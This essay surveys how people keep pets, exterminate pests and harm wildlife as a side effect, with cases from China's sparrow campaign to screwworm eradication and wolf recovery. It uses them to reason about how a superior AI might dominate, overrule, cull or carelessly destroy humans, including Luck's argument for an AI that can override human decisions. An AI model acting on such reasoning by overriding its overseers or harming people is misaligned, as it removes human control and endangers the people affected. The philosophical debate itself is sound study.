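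Sparrow spends most of the paper defending the third step, and argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, because people's choices would last only as long as it allowed. A superior AI that asked people what they wanted and carried it out, like a civil service, would be better, but humans still could not overthrow it. Republicans want power to be "hostage to reason", which means that citizens who reject a government's reasons can check its power and in the end overthrow it.

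Engineers might try to build an AI that could never want to act against people. Sparrow accepts that this could preserve freedom if it made such acts impossible, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. The limit might also be dangerous, because an AI with a fixed idea of human interests would keep acting on it even if people changed their minds or its designers had got it wrong at the start.

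Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which holds that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them, and Sparrow expects that people would pander to an AI for similar reasons. They would also find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react.

Philosophers disagree about who or what can dominate, and about whether domination requires the stronger party to use its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* lists both as open questions, and Sparrow's argument depends on unused power counting as domination. The argument also fits people better than dogs, because Pettit's definition refers to people's own judgement of their interests. Humans would know what they had lost, which can't be said of a dog that has no opinion about sterilization.

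Sparrow's worry is about freedom itself and would apply even if the AI never did anything wrong. Pet-keeping adds a practical worry, because people's affection for their pets has not prevented harm to animals that had no way to object. Flat-faced dogs suffer because of the tastes of people who are fond of them, and healthy pets end up in shelters when their owners' lives change.

### Is domination always bad?

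A good life may matter more than freedom from domination. Luck says that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak embraced the idea of people becoming "the family pet". Dogs offer some support for this view: a stray in 1973 had no master, but if a dogcatcher took it to a typical shelter, it would probably die there within a week. Most people would rather be Frankie than that stray. Sparrow allows that there could be circumstances in which people should accept becoming an AI's pets, but wants them to see it as a threat and to weigh the freedom they would lose.

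Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow more directly by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere in human choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to reject that conclusion and therefore to doubt that people should want complete freedom. In Luck's example, a corrupted future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that can overrule people would stop the attack, while one that can never act against their interests would not. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

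Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. But children grow up, and courts can remove them from abusive parents. The comparison with God is also imperfect, because believers take God to be good by nature, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and could fail. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

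Law could also limit the master's power. A court-appointed guardian of an adult with severe dementia may decide where that person lives and what treatment they receive, but must act in the person's interests, and a judge can replace a guardian who does not. These limits make the guardian's power much less arbitrary, and so less dominating, since Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. Guardianship works because the state is stronger than the guardian. People would need something equally strong to enforce the rules on a superior AI, perhaps other AIs, and they would then depend on that enforcer.

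*Zoopolis* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, proposes that domestic animals should be citizens. Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that these animals belong in human society as members because people brought them into it and made them dependent on it. As citizens, the animals would have a right to live there, to receive health care and to have their interests count when governments make decisions. People who know an animal well would infer what it wants from its behaviour, much as carers do for people with severe cognitive disabilities, who are citizens although many cannot vote or argue. They reject the view that domestication is so unjust that people should let domestic species die out.

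Their proposal shows that dependence and rights are compatible in principle. Humans would be easier to include than dogs, since they can say what they want. But no country has given animals citizenship, so there is no evidence of how durable it would be. The stronger party would have to grant it and then keep honouring it when that became a burden. Sparrow would presumably answer that citizens are still pets if another party can cancel their rights at will.

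### Who becomes a pet

About 71 million American households have a dog and 53 million have a cat. American laboratories used 37,583 dogs in 2025, so an American dog is far more likely to be a pet than a research subject. Chickens and rats lack that advantage, although people keep some of both as pets.

People also increasingly choose the individual animal. Rowan and Kartal cite surveys in which, over ten years, the share of dogs that owners had deliberately bought or adopted rose from 46% to 62%, while the share bred in the owner's home fell from 5% to under 1%. Fewer dogs arrived as strays or from friends and relatives. Breeders, guided by buyers' tastes, therefore decide much of what the next generation will be like.

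Minsky hoped that computers might keep people as pets, but he did not say how many they would keep. Dogs are numerous partly because so many households each want their own. A single AI that enjoyed human company might be satisfied with a few thousand people, and it would choose which ones.

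## Pests: when people exterminate animals and when they stop

A pest is an animal that people want fewer of, and the label depends on the animal's role as much as its species. People keep Norway rats as pets, study them in laboratories, and call only the ones in sewers pests.

People exterminate pests largely because they interfere with human life. Sewer rats, for example, spoil food and carry disease. But dogs transmit nearly all the rabies that kills people, an estimated 59,000 a year, and health agencies recommend vaccinating dogs rather than exterminating them. Animals treated as pests usually meet three other conditions. They are numerous, so their damage adds up and nobody worries that they will die out. They have little emotional appeal, like the tick that raters were so unwilling to save. And they have no owners, hunters, charities or other defenders who would object if they disappeared.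 These conditions describe typical pests, but people have also treated large, magnificent animals as vermin, including the wolves and eagles that governments once paid people to kill.

### When killing stops paying

People who kill pests to save money should continue until the next kill costs more than the damage it prevents. Suppose a farm has 1,000 rabbits and each eats $10 worth of crops a year. As rabbits become scarce, the farmer spends longer looking for each one, so suppose the next kill costs $2,000 / *N* when *N* rabbits are left.

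| Rabbits left | Cost of the next kill | Damage it prevents in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 | $10 |
| 500 | $4 | $10 |
| 200 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $40 | $10 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $10 |

The farmer should stop killing rabbits when about 200 are left. Reaching that point costs roughly $3,200 and prevents $8,000 of damage a year. Killing the last 200 would cost nearly $11,800 and prevent only another $2,000 a year.

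This version of the rule covers only one year. The surviving rabbits will breed, so the farmer will pay for more shooting every year. Killing all of them would end both the damage and the shooting, and would pay for itself within about six years if no rabbits moved in from the farm next door.

### What eradication requires

Eradication means removing every member of a population from an area, while control means keeping its numbers down. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests*, note that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent, despite many attempts. Their criteria, a version of which appeared in 1995, include three conditions without which eradication is impossible:

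1. People must remove the animals faster than they breed, at every population density. This is hardest near the end, when the survivors are difficult to find and have plenty of food.
2. No animals can arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can breed must be within reach of the traps, poison or guns. If a few never touch bait, they will found the next population.

Eradication may still be a worse choice than control. That depends on whether people can detect the last few animals, whether the long-term benefits exceed the costs, and whether the public will accept the campaign.

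Most successful eradications have been on islands, because the sea keeps new animals out. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) counts at least 1,300 attempts on islands worldwide, and the first success appears to have been the removal of goats from Norfolk Island in 1857.

Even on an island, it is hard to know when to stop, because finding no animals after a poison drop does not prove that none survived, and searching everywhere is expensive. According to Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication*, managers normally wait until any survivors have multiplied enough to be obvious, and then repeat the whole operation.

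### China's war on sparrows

In 1955 Chinese farmers complained that sparrows were eating their grain. Mao Zedong put sparrows on a list of "four pests", with rats, flies and mosquitoes, that the country was to eliminate within seven years. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how local governments mobilised millions of state employees and volunteers in 1958 to destroy nests, break eggs, kill chicks and shoot adult birds with slingshots. People also banged pots and pans to keep sparrows from landing until the birds dropped dead from exhaustion. By the usual estimate, people killed about two billion sparrows in two years, and the species almost disappeared from China. Cost did little to limit the campaign, because the state could call on so much labour.

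Biologists had warned against exterminating sparrows. Sparrows eat grain, but they also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences cited the Prussian king Frederick the Great, who tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744 and later imported them after insects multiplied.

The planners had left the sparrows' benefit to crops out of the control rule. A sparrow eats grain worth *d* but saves crops worth *b* by eating insects, so killing it is worthwhile only if *d* − *b* is more than the cost of the kill. If *b* is larger than *d*, people should not kill any sparrows, however cheaply they can do it.

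Frank and colleagues tried to measure the effect of killing sparrows on harvests and on the famine of 1959–61, which killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people. Nobody had counted sparrows or insects in each county at the time, so the researchers used modern bird sightings, climate and terrain to estimate how suitable each county was for sparrows. They then checked whether conditions worsened more after 1958 in the more suitable counties than in the others, a method called difference-in-differences.

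Between 1954–57 and 1958–61, yearly deaths per 1,000 people rose from 12.3 to 21.2 in the half of counties most suitable for sparrows, and from 11.8 to 17.9 in the other half. The increase was 2.8 deaths per 1,000 larger where there were probably more sparrows to lose. When Frank and colleagues weighted counties by population and allowed for lasting differences between them, their estimate of this gap rose to 5.1.

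Harvests showed a similar pattern. A county whose suitability was one standard deviation higher lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts cannot easily reach them, showed no such extra loss. That makes insects a more likely explanation than drought, although sweet potatoes may also have held up because the government began letting farmers grow them for themselves.

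Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the lost harvest and nearly two million deaths to the killing of sparrows. The death estimate is less certain than the harvest estimate. It depends on the assumption that the effects grow in proportion to a county's suitability for sparrows. With the more detailed measure of suitability, the rise in deaths over 1958–61 as a whole is not statistically significant, though there was a sharp peak in 1960. Government policy also made the losses deadlier, because officials expected better harvests without sparrows and took more grain from the counties where harvests had fallen most.

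The campaign against sparrows ended because of the ecological damage it caused. In 1959, insects spread through the countryside and stripped trees bare in major cities. That November, the academy's party secretary sent Mao a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows, and in March 1960 Mao replaced them with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union to restore the population, though the evidence for this is weak.

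The scientists succeeded by arguing that sparrows were useful, but only after most of the sparrows were dead. Humans might also be useful to a superior AI in a way it had overlooked, but this would protect them only if the AI found out before it acted.

### How sterile flies eradicated the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots burrow into the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, including people. A female can lay her eggs in a wound as small as a tick bite, and the infection can kill a cow. The last Texas outbreak before 2026 affected almost 1.5 million cattle and caused $375 million in damage, according to Fortune (2026).

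People have eradicated screwworm flies from large areas without having to find them. Technicians breed the flies in a factory, sterilize them with gamma radiation and release them, mostly from aircraft (USDA, 2026). A wild female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

The arithmetic is very different from shooting rabbits. Suppose there are *W* wild flies and people release *S* sterile ones in every generation, which are equally good at finding mates. If the wild population would otherwise grow fivefold in a generation, then

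next generation = 5*W* × *W* / (*W* + *S*).

The table shows what happens to a million wild flies when people release nine million sterile ones each time. The American entomologist Edward Knipling, who devised the method, used a similar example.

| Generation | Wild flies | Sterile flies per wild fly | Fertile matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 131,579 | 68 | 1.4% |
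| 4 | 9,480 | 949 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | almost none |
| 6 | 0 | – | – |

When people hunt a pest with guns, the last animals are the most expensive to kill. But releasing the same number of sterile flies works better as the wild flies become scarcer, so it makes sense to continue until none are left. The expense of reaching the last survivors would therefore give humans little protection from a superior AI that could invent new methods.

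The method fails if people release too few sterile flies. In this example, the wild population shrinks only if they release more than four for each wild fly. If they released three million, a quarter of matings would be fertile and the million wild flies would become 1.25 million.

The first large campaign cleared the screwworm fly from Florida and the rest of the southeastern United States between 1957 and 1959, according to Skoda (2025). USDA dates eradication from the whole country to 1966, but the fly came back. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports 473 confirmed cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Panama-Colombia border.

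They stopped there because clearing most of South America with the existing method would probably be too expensive, while Panama is narrow enough for a permanent barrier of sterile flies. A factory completed there in 2006 could produce up to 100 million flies a week. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has paid 90% of the programme's costs and estimated in 2025 that the programme saved the American cattle industry $2.3 billion a year.

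### The screwworm's return

The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama's cases rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500, according to USDA's *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*. The fly moved north through Central America and Mexico and reached the United States in June 2026.

The American outbreak looked small at first. There were 48 cases by the end of August, only four of them in that month, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins contrasted this with earlier predictions of disaster. But *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reported 116 cases on 6 November, and *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) put the total ten days later at 139 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The true number could be higher, since infected deer may die unseen.

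The main difficulty is a shortage of sterile flies. The United States released about 500 million a week in the 1960s and 1970s, but the old factories closed once the danger had passed. When Rollins asked for 400 to 500 million a week, the only factory in the hemisphere was making 100 million. A second opened in Mexico in June 2026, but the shortage was still hampering the response in late November, according to *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026). Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme, blamed the closures on "overconfidence".

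Success weakened the case for spending on the factories, because people could no longer see the damage that the flies were preventing. USDA has also turned down a cheaper option, a poisoned bait, because it would attract "literally every fly within an area", according to Fortune.

### Whether to end a species on purpose

New genetic methods could make it affordable to eradicate the screwworm everywhere. Scientists have bred a strain whose females die as larvae unless they receive an antibiotic, so a factory can produce only males. They could also add a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half. A gene drive that killed females could spread through a wild population and make the population collapse.

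In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked when it would be right to eliminate a species this way. Most of the group, which included philosophers, ecologists and geneticists, found the case for ending the screwworm compelling. Its maggots cause slow, painful deaths, the fly's return suggests that only full extinction will last, and its removal from North and Central America did no known serious ecological harm. The argument against extinction is that the species may have value in itself.

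Kaebnick and colleagues were more reluctant to exterminate other pests. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but ending it requires eliminating only the parasite, so the mosquitoes that carry it could survive. On islands where rats and mice threaten rare birds, they thought a gene drive might be acceptable if it could not spread elsewhere. But they would not accept a significant risk of making rats or mice extinct worldwide.

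The objection to exterminating a pest is that the species would be lost, which gives an individual rat very little protection. Under this view, people may poison millions of rats as long as enough remain elsewhere. A similar moral rule for humans would forbid an AI to drive them extinct but would allow it to kill most of them.

Kaebnick and colleagues also suspect that people are willing to drive the screwworm extinct partly because they dislike parasites and rank some animals below others. For instance, conservationists kill lice that live only on condors to protect the condors. One of the group adds, in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, that "mere economic interest would not suffice" to justify extinction. Yet governments eradicated the screwworm across a continent in large part for economic reasons, and hardly anyone objected. People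 also tend to worry less about species they wipe out unintentionally, such as a North American locust that disappeared when farmers settled its breeding grounds.

### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand is trying to eradicate some introduced mammals to save its native birds. Before people arrived, its only land mammals were bats, and many native birds nest on the ground or cannot fly. An often-repeated estimate is that introduced predators kill 25 million native birds a year. In 2016 the government set a goal of eradicating rats, possums and mustelids (stoats, ferrets and weasels) from the whole country by 2050, and it has since added feral cats.

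New Zealand has cleared many islands of pests. In 2001 helicopters dropped about 120 tonnes of poisoned bait on Campbell Island, which covers 113 square kilometres, and killed all its rats. The country's two main islands together are about 2,300 times as large. Landcare Research says eradication requires putting every pest animal at risk, which is much harder among farms, sheds and houses. The Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* also stresses that managers must stop animals from returning while they remove the last ones.

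A local project removed the rats, stoats and weasels from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula by late 2023, although about 20,000 people live there. Few animals can walk back in, because the sea surrounds most of the peninsula and an airport runs across the narrow strip that joins it to the city. Most of the mainland has no such barrier. Aerial drops of the poison 1080 can kill nearly all the rats in a forest, but their numbers often recover within a few years.

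Removing pests could backfire ecologically here too. Mice are not among the target species, and they can multiply when people remove the rats that compete with them and eat them. The Department of Conservation's *Analysis of the target pest species for Predator Free 2050* concludes that the overall effect on native species is hard to predict. Mao's planners ignored this kind of uncertainty, whereas New Zealand has studied it in advance.

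Cost has been the main limit so far. In 2025 the government closed the company that funded the largest projects and gave its work to the Department of Conservation. Some people also object on moral grounds, especially to the poison 1080, but opponents often emphasise the danger to dogs, deer and drinking water rather than the deaths of rats.

Many people who trap stoats do it because they love birds. Sympathy for one animal can be a reason to kill another, so an AI that cared about living things might still turn against humans, who have destroyed much wildlife.

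### Whether pests must die humanely

The laws that restrict how people kill pests are much weaker than the laws for pets and laboratory animals. In Britain a scientist needs a licence to cause a rat even as much pain as a needle would, but a householder can legally poison a rat of the same species with an anticoagulant, which causes internal bleeding and usually takes several days to kill. Georgia Mason and Kate Littin reviewed rodent control methods in 2003 and found that these poisons caused pain and distress, while a well-designed snap trap could be fairly humane.

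The main animal welfare law in England and Wales covers wild animals only while they are under human control, so it protects a rat in a cage trap but not one in a sewer. In 2010 a court convicted a man who had caught a grey squirrel and drowned it in a water butt. He could legally have killed it quickly, but releasing it would have been an offence.

Restrictions on glue traps are the clearest example of a limit on cruelty to pests. A rat or mouse sticks to the board and may struggle for hours or days before it dies or someone kills it. New Zealand has required government approval to use glue traps since 2015. England has banned their use against rodents since July 2024, except by licensed pest controllers who need them to protect public health or safety and have no satisfactory alternative. Anyone can buy one in most of the United States. The English law allows glue traps for insects, which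 suggests that people's treatment of a pest depends partly on how much of a mind they think it has.

The ban required little sacrifice, because snap traps do the same job. Governments still allow anticoagulants, which kill far more rodents but are harder to replace. Kaebnick and colleagues argue that gene drives would be more humane than traps and poisons, because they reduce numbers by preventing births. That would remove much of the suffering, but the aim would still be to get rid of the rats.

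When governments restrict anticoagulant rodent poisons, they often do so to protect other animals. California has banned most uses of the strongest ones since 2021, mainly because owls, hawks and mountain lions were dying after eating poisoned rodents.

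## Wild animals harmed as a side effect

Owls and mountain lions in California have died after eating poisoned rodents, though nobody was trying to kill them. On land, unintended harm of this kind has probably reduced wildlife more than hunting and pest control have. At sea, however, the largest cause of loss is fishing, which is deliberate.

### What drives the losses

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, ranked the direct causes of damage to nature since about 1970. Díaz, Settele and colleagues (2019), in *Summary for policymakers of the global assessment report*, put them in this order:

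1. changes in the use of land and sea, mainly the spread of farming
2. direct exploitation, such as fishing, hunting and logging
3. climate change
4. pollution
5. invasive species

Of the five causes, only direct exploitation targets living things, and some of those are trees. Loggers want the timber, and the animals that live in the forest lose their homes as a side effect. The other four causes also harm animals mostly as a side effect. Plastic in the sea, for example, affects 86% of marine turtle species and 44% of seabird species.

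The IPBES ranking does not show how far apart the causes are. Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, searched 45,162 studies for ones that compared at least two of the causes, and found 163. They split these into pairwise comparisons and scored each cause by how often it ranked above another. Land and sea use came first, but its lead over direct exploitation was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.92). Pollution came third, ahead of climate change.

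Despite the overall tie, the order differed between land and sea. On land, land use ranked significantly above exploitation. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order, so that order is a poor guide to any particular place. Exploitation may also score a little too high, because scientists have more data on the populations that people hunt and fish.

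These rankings measure biodiversity loss, not the number of animals harmed. Researchers can estimate how many wild fish people catch, but there is no comparable global count of the animals that die when people clear a forest to grow soybeans.

### Farmland and the weight of mammals

A thousand years ago people farmed about 4 million square kilometres, less than 4% of the world's habitable land (land that is not ice or desert). People now farm 48 million, or 44% of it, according to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024). Livestock and their feed take up 80% of the farmland and provide 17% of the world's calories. So raising farm animals, mainly for meat and dairy, occupies about 35% of all habitable land.

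FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports that total farmland shrank by about 2% over those years, while the value of what each hectare produced rose by more than 60%. But the area under crops grew by about 80 million hectares, with the largest increases in Africa, South America and South-East Asia. Abandoned pasture elsewhere does little to help animals that live only in tropical forests.

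Wild mammals' share of the total weight, or biomass, of all mammals also fell from about half in 1850 to roughly 5% in 2020, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). Lior Greenspoon and colleagues reconstructed mammal biomass back to 1850, and the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises their work.

| Biomass (million tonnes) | 1850 | Recent |
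|---|---|---|
| Wild mammals on land | 50–70 | 20 |
| Wild mammals at sea | 130 | 40 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | 200 | 1,100 |

Estimates of the total mass of wild land mammals in 1850 range from 50 to 70 million tonnes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives the lower figure, and the institute's rounded totals imply the higher one. By the article's figures, the world's dogs now weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals.

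This decline, which people often cite as a measure of human expansion, overstates side-effect harm because much of it came from deliberate killing. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the lost weight was at sea, where whalers hunted the animals. Hunting also explains some of the loss on land. African elephants, which people killed for ivory, together weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do today.

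Livestock have added to the total biomass of land mammals as well as replacing wild animals. That total has more than quadrupled since 1850, because fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops let the same land feed far more animals.

The estimates for wild mammals are rough, especially for 1850, and researchers dispute even the recent ones. A rival method gives a total of 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call unreasonably high in *Reply to Santini et al*. Even if wild land mammals weighed that much, the wild share of mammal biomass would be only about 8%.

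### The Rocky Mountain locust

The clearest case of side-effect harm is the Rocky Mountain locust, which Americans had tried hard to kill. In 1875 a swarm 1,800 miles long and 110 miles wide, about the size of Spain, crossed the western United States, according to *A little history on the Rocky Mountain locust* (Feidt, 2002). The locusts ate wheat, apple trees, and even fence posts and laundry.

A-Z Animals' *The Locust Plague That Covered 198,000 Square Miles Then Vanished* describes an 1877 Nebraska law that made people aged 16 to 60 help fight the locusts at hatching time or pay a $10 fine. Other states paid bounties. Much of this effort went into the farmland that the swarms invaded. The entomologist Charles Riley wrote in his 1880 government report, *The Rocky Mountain Locust*, that it was at least as important to work out how to destroy the insect in its permanent breeding grounds.

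Settlers wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust without knowing it, according to the entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood's 2003 essay in High Country News, *The death of the Super Hopper*. Between outbreaks the locusts retreated to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana, which were also the best places to farm. Settlers diverted the streams for irrigation, grazed cattle and sheep along the banks and got rid of the beavers. Ploughs and hooves destroyed the ground where the locusts laid their eggs, according to Mental Floss' *The Locust that Ate the American West*. Scientists caught the last live specimens in about 1902.

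The evidence for Lockwood's theory is circumstantial, since nobody watched the last locusts die out. Deliberate killing may also have helped reduce their numbers. Anatomical studies, and DNA from locusts frozen in glaciers, showed that the locust was a separate species. This contradicted a rival idea that it never went extinct because it was just the swarming form of a grasshopper that is still alive. Lockwood has called it the only pest species humans have driven to extinction.

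The settlers unintentionally met the conditions that Bomford and O'Brien set for eradication. Every locust that could breed was within reach, and no others could arrive from elsewhere.

Unlike shooting rabbits, side-effect harm does not become more expensive as the animals become scarcer. Suppose a field would earn a farmer *v* after costs, *n* wild animals live on it, and the farmer would give up *w* to spare each one. The farmer ploughs the field if

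*v* > *w* × *n*.

If the farmer does not care about the animals at all, *w* is zero, and the field is worth ploughing whether it contains a million locusts or the last ten. A farmer who cares a little will plough more readily as the animals become scarcer, unless each one matters more when few are left. Endangered-species laws are roughly an attempt to make each animal count for more as its species becomes rarer.

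People can destroy a species without any hostility towards it if they want a lot of land and are indifferent to what happens to the species. Soares expects superior AI to harm people in the same way.

### What people spend on nature

People care at least a little about wildlife, and their spending gives a rough idea of how much. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report *State of Finance for Nature 2026* estimates that the world spent $220 billion in 2023 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature. Governments provided about 90% of it. The table compares this with subsidies that encourage environmental damage. The shares of world output are approximate, calculated from UNEP's statement that $571 billion would be 0.5%.

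| Money in 2023 | $ billion | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on biodiversity and landscapes | 82 | 0.07% |
| All spending on nature | 220 | 0.2% |
| Harmful farm subsidies | 410 | 0.4% |
| All harmful subsidies | 2,400 | 2% |

Governments therefore spend about 12 times as much on harmful subsidies as on nature. Nearly half of the subsidies go to fossil fuels, and most of the rest make farming, water and transport cheaper. Fishing subsidies alone come to about $60 billion. The subsidies are meant to help people, and the damage to wildlife is a side effect.

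In UNEP's starker headline comparison, more than $30 harms nature for every dollar that helps it. That ratio includes $4.9 trillion of private finance, which UNEP classified mainly by industry. It counted money going into industries that put heavy pressure on nature as harmful, without checking how carefully each company operates. Comparing subsidies with spending on nature is fairer, but the spending figures are also rough because UNEP estimated them by applying the same fixed percentages to every country's budget.

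Much of the $220 billion also protects human interests. It includes $66 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing, and $15 billion for managing wastewater. Under UNEP's definition, projects must benefit people as well as biodiversity. Even the $82 billion pays for some landscapes that prevent floods or attract tourists.

Advocates of conservation often appeal to self-interest as well. Díaz and colleagues warn that the loss of pollinators puts crops worth $235 billion to $577 billion a year at risk. In Stockholm Resilience Centre's *IPBES report* (2026), the economist Stephen Polasky, who co-chaired a later IPBES assessment, calls biodiversity loss one of the most serious threats to business. He adds that companies often find it more profitable to damage nature than to protect it. Bees that pollinate almonds have some protection because they are useful, but self-interest gives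 people no reason to protect a beetle that nobody needs.

The $82 billion is therefore probably more than governments spend on wildlife for its own sake, and it is about half of what Americans alone spend on their pets. But governments do spend something on wildlife for its own sake. In the American data that Moore and colleagues analysed, the median endangered species received roughly $40,000 a year, and most such species have no commercial value.

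Government budgets also leave out part of the cost of sparing animals. They don't include the harvest lost when a government bans farming in a nature reserve, or what a business spends when a law makes it change its equipment.

### Cheap ways to avoid harm

People may do little voluntarily to avoid harming animals, even when the solution is cheap, as shrimp fishing shows. Sea turtles breathe air, so they can drown in shrimp trawl nets. In 1990 the US National Research Council estimated that American shrimp trawling killed between 5,000 and 50,000 loggerhead turtles a year. A turtle excluder device is a metal grid inside the net that lets shrimp pass between its bars but stops turtles, which slide out through a flap. It costs a few hundred dollars and lets about 97% of turtles escape, although some shrimp escape too.

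American government scientists had a working design by about 1980 and encouraged shrimpers to use it, but very few did. The government began to require the devices in 1987, and two years later shrimpers blockaded ports in Texas and Louisiana in protest. A shrimper who was the only one to use the device would have lost part of the catch to competitors, much as an egg farmer who was the only one to give up cages would have lost money.

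Congress also restricted imports of wild-caught shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles to a similar standard. Several countries then required the devices so they could keep selling to Americans. The shrimpers who refused the devices had little against turtles and would have borne only a small cost. Their refusal gives a reason to doubt that a superior AI would spare people just because doing so would take little effort.

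Wildlife crossings have spread with less compulsion, partly because they protect drivers. In Canada's Banff National Park, the government fenced the main highway and built overpasses and underpasses for animals, and collisions with large animals fell by more than 80%. Marcel Huijser and colleagues estimated in 2009 that hitting a deer cost about $6,600 on average, including repairs and injuries, and hitting a moose about $30,800. At those costs, a crossing on a busy road through deer country can pay for itself.

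Governments have been slow to build wildlife crossings. American drivers hit more than a million large animals a year, but the United States had no federal programme dedicated to crossings until 2021, when it set aside $350 million over five years.

In Britain, volunteers go out on spring nights and carry toads across roads in buckets. Helping the toads neither saves money, since a toad does no damage to a car, nor brings in any income, and no law requires it.

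Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in 2014 that between 365 million and 988 million birds a year die flying into buildings in the United States. Closely spaced dots or lines on windows make the glass visible to birds. After nearly 1,000 birds died in one night at Chicago's McCormick Place convention centre in October 2023, its owner covered the windows with dotted film for about $1.2 million, and bird deaths there fell by about 95%. No law required the change, but the deaths had made international news.

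New York City has required bird-friendly materials in new buildings since 2021, and some other cities have similar rules. Most existing buildings are exempt, and few owners have treated their windows voluntarily. Loss and colleagues estimate that a typical house kills about two birds a year, so its owner may never notice.

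## How wolves, whales and birds of prey went from persecution to protection

For centuries, governments paid people to kill wolves and hawks, and companies built fleets to hunt whales. These killings were deliberate, unlike the deaths of toads on British roads or birds that fly into windows. Many of the same governments later made killing these animals a crime. The animals had hardly changed, so the explanation must lie in what they cost or earned people, what people knew about them, and who had a say in how they were treated.

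### How Americans got rid of wolves

A bounty is a payment for each animal killed, usually made when the hunter delivers its scalp or ears. The Massachusetts Bay Colony offered one for wolves in 1630, and other colonies and states followed. In the West, hunters shot nearly all the bison, and wolves turned to the cattle and sheep that took the bison's place. Montana paid bounties on 80,730 wolves between 1883 and 1918, at an average of about $4.25 each.

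Bounties rarely remove the last animals. The payment stays the same while each remaining wolf takes longer to find, so hunters give up. Some hunters also spared breeding females to protect their income. In 1915 Congress gave the Bureau of Biological Survey, a federal agency, $125,000 to hire salaried hunters, who could spend months pursuing a single wolf. They set traps, dug pups out of dens and put strychnine in carcasses.

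At least 250,000 wolves probably lived in what is now the United States before Europeans arrived, according to New Vision's *Trump makes fresh attempt to remove protections for wolves* (2026). By the 1960s, several hundred were left in the lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii). Nearly all of them lived in northern Minnesota, and the state kept paying bounties for killing wolves until 1965. Even in Yellowstone National Park, staff killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926, after which none remained there.

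### How wolves came back

Biologists began to question the killing when few wolves were left. Adolph Murie studied wolves in Alaska and reported in 1944 that they mostly took young, old and sick wild sheep. Aldo Leopold, who had shot wolves as a young forest ranger, argued in 1949 that deer without predators would strip a mountain bare. Yellowstone had a similar problem with elk after the government paid to remove the wolves, and in the winter of 1961–62 rangers killed more than 4,000 elk.

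Over the same decades, the number of people who depended on livestock fell sharply. About 30% of Americans lived on farms in 1920 and fewer than 5% in 1970. In 1972 President Nixon banned the poisoning of predators on federal land. The Endangered Species Act followed in 1973, after votes of 92 to 0 in the Senate and 355 to 4 in the House.

Those votes are poor evidence that Congress had come to like wolves. The Act protected any species in danger, so wolves benefited along with cranes and butterflies. It also cost ranchers almost nothing at first, because most of them kept cattle where there were no wolves.

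After some twenty years of argument over whether to bring wolves back, the US government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone in 1995 and 1996, and another 35 in central Idaho. It classed them as "experimental", so ranchers could legally shoot a wolf they caught attacking livestock. A conservation group also paid ranchers for livestock that wolves killed.

Colorado voters approved a wolf reintroduction in 2020 with 50.9% of the vote. Support came mainly from Denver and other cities, and most of the rural counties where the wolves would live voted no. The state released the first ten wolves in December 2023. New Vision cites an estimate of around 7,600 gray wolves in the lower 48 states today, about 3% of the original number.

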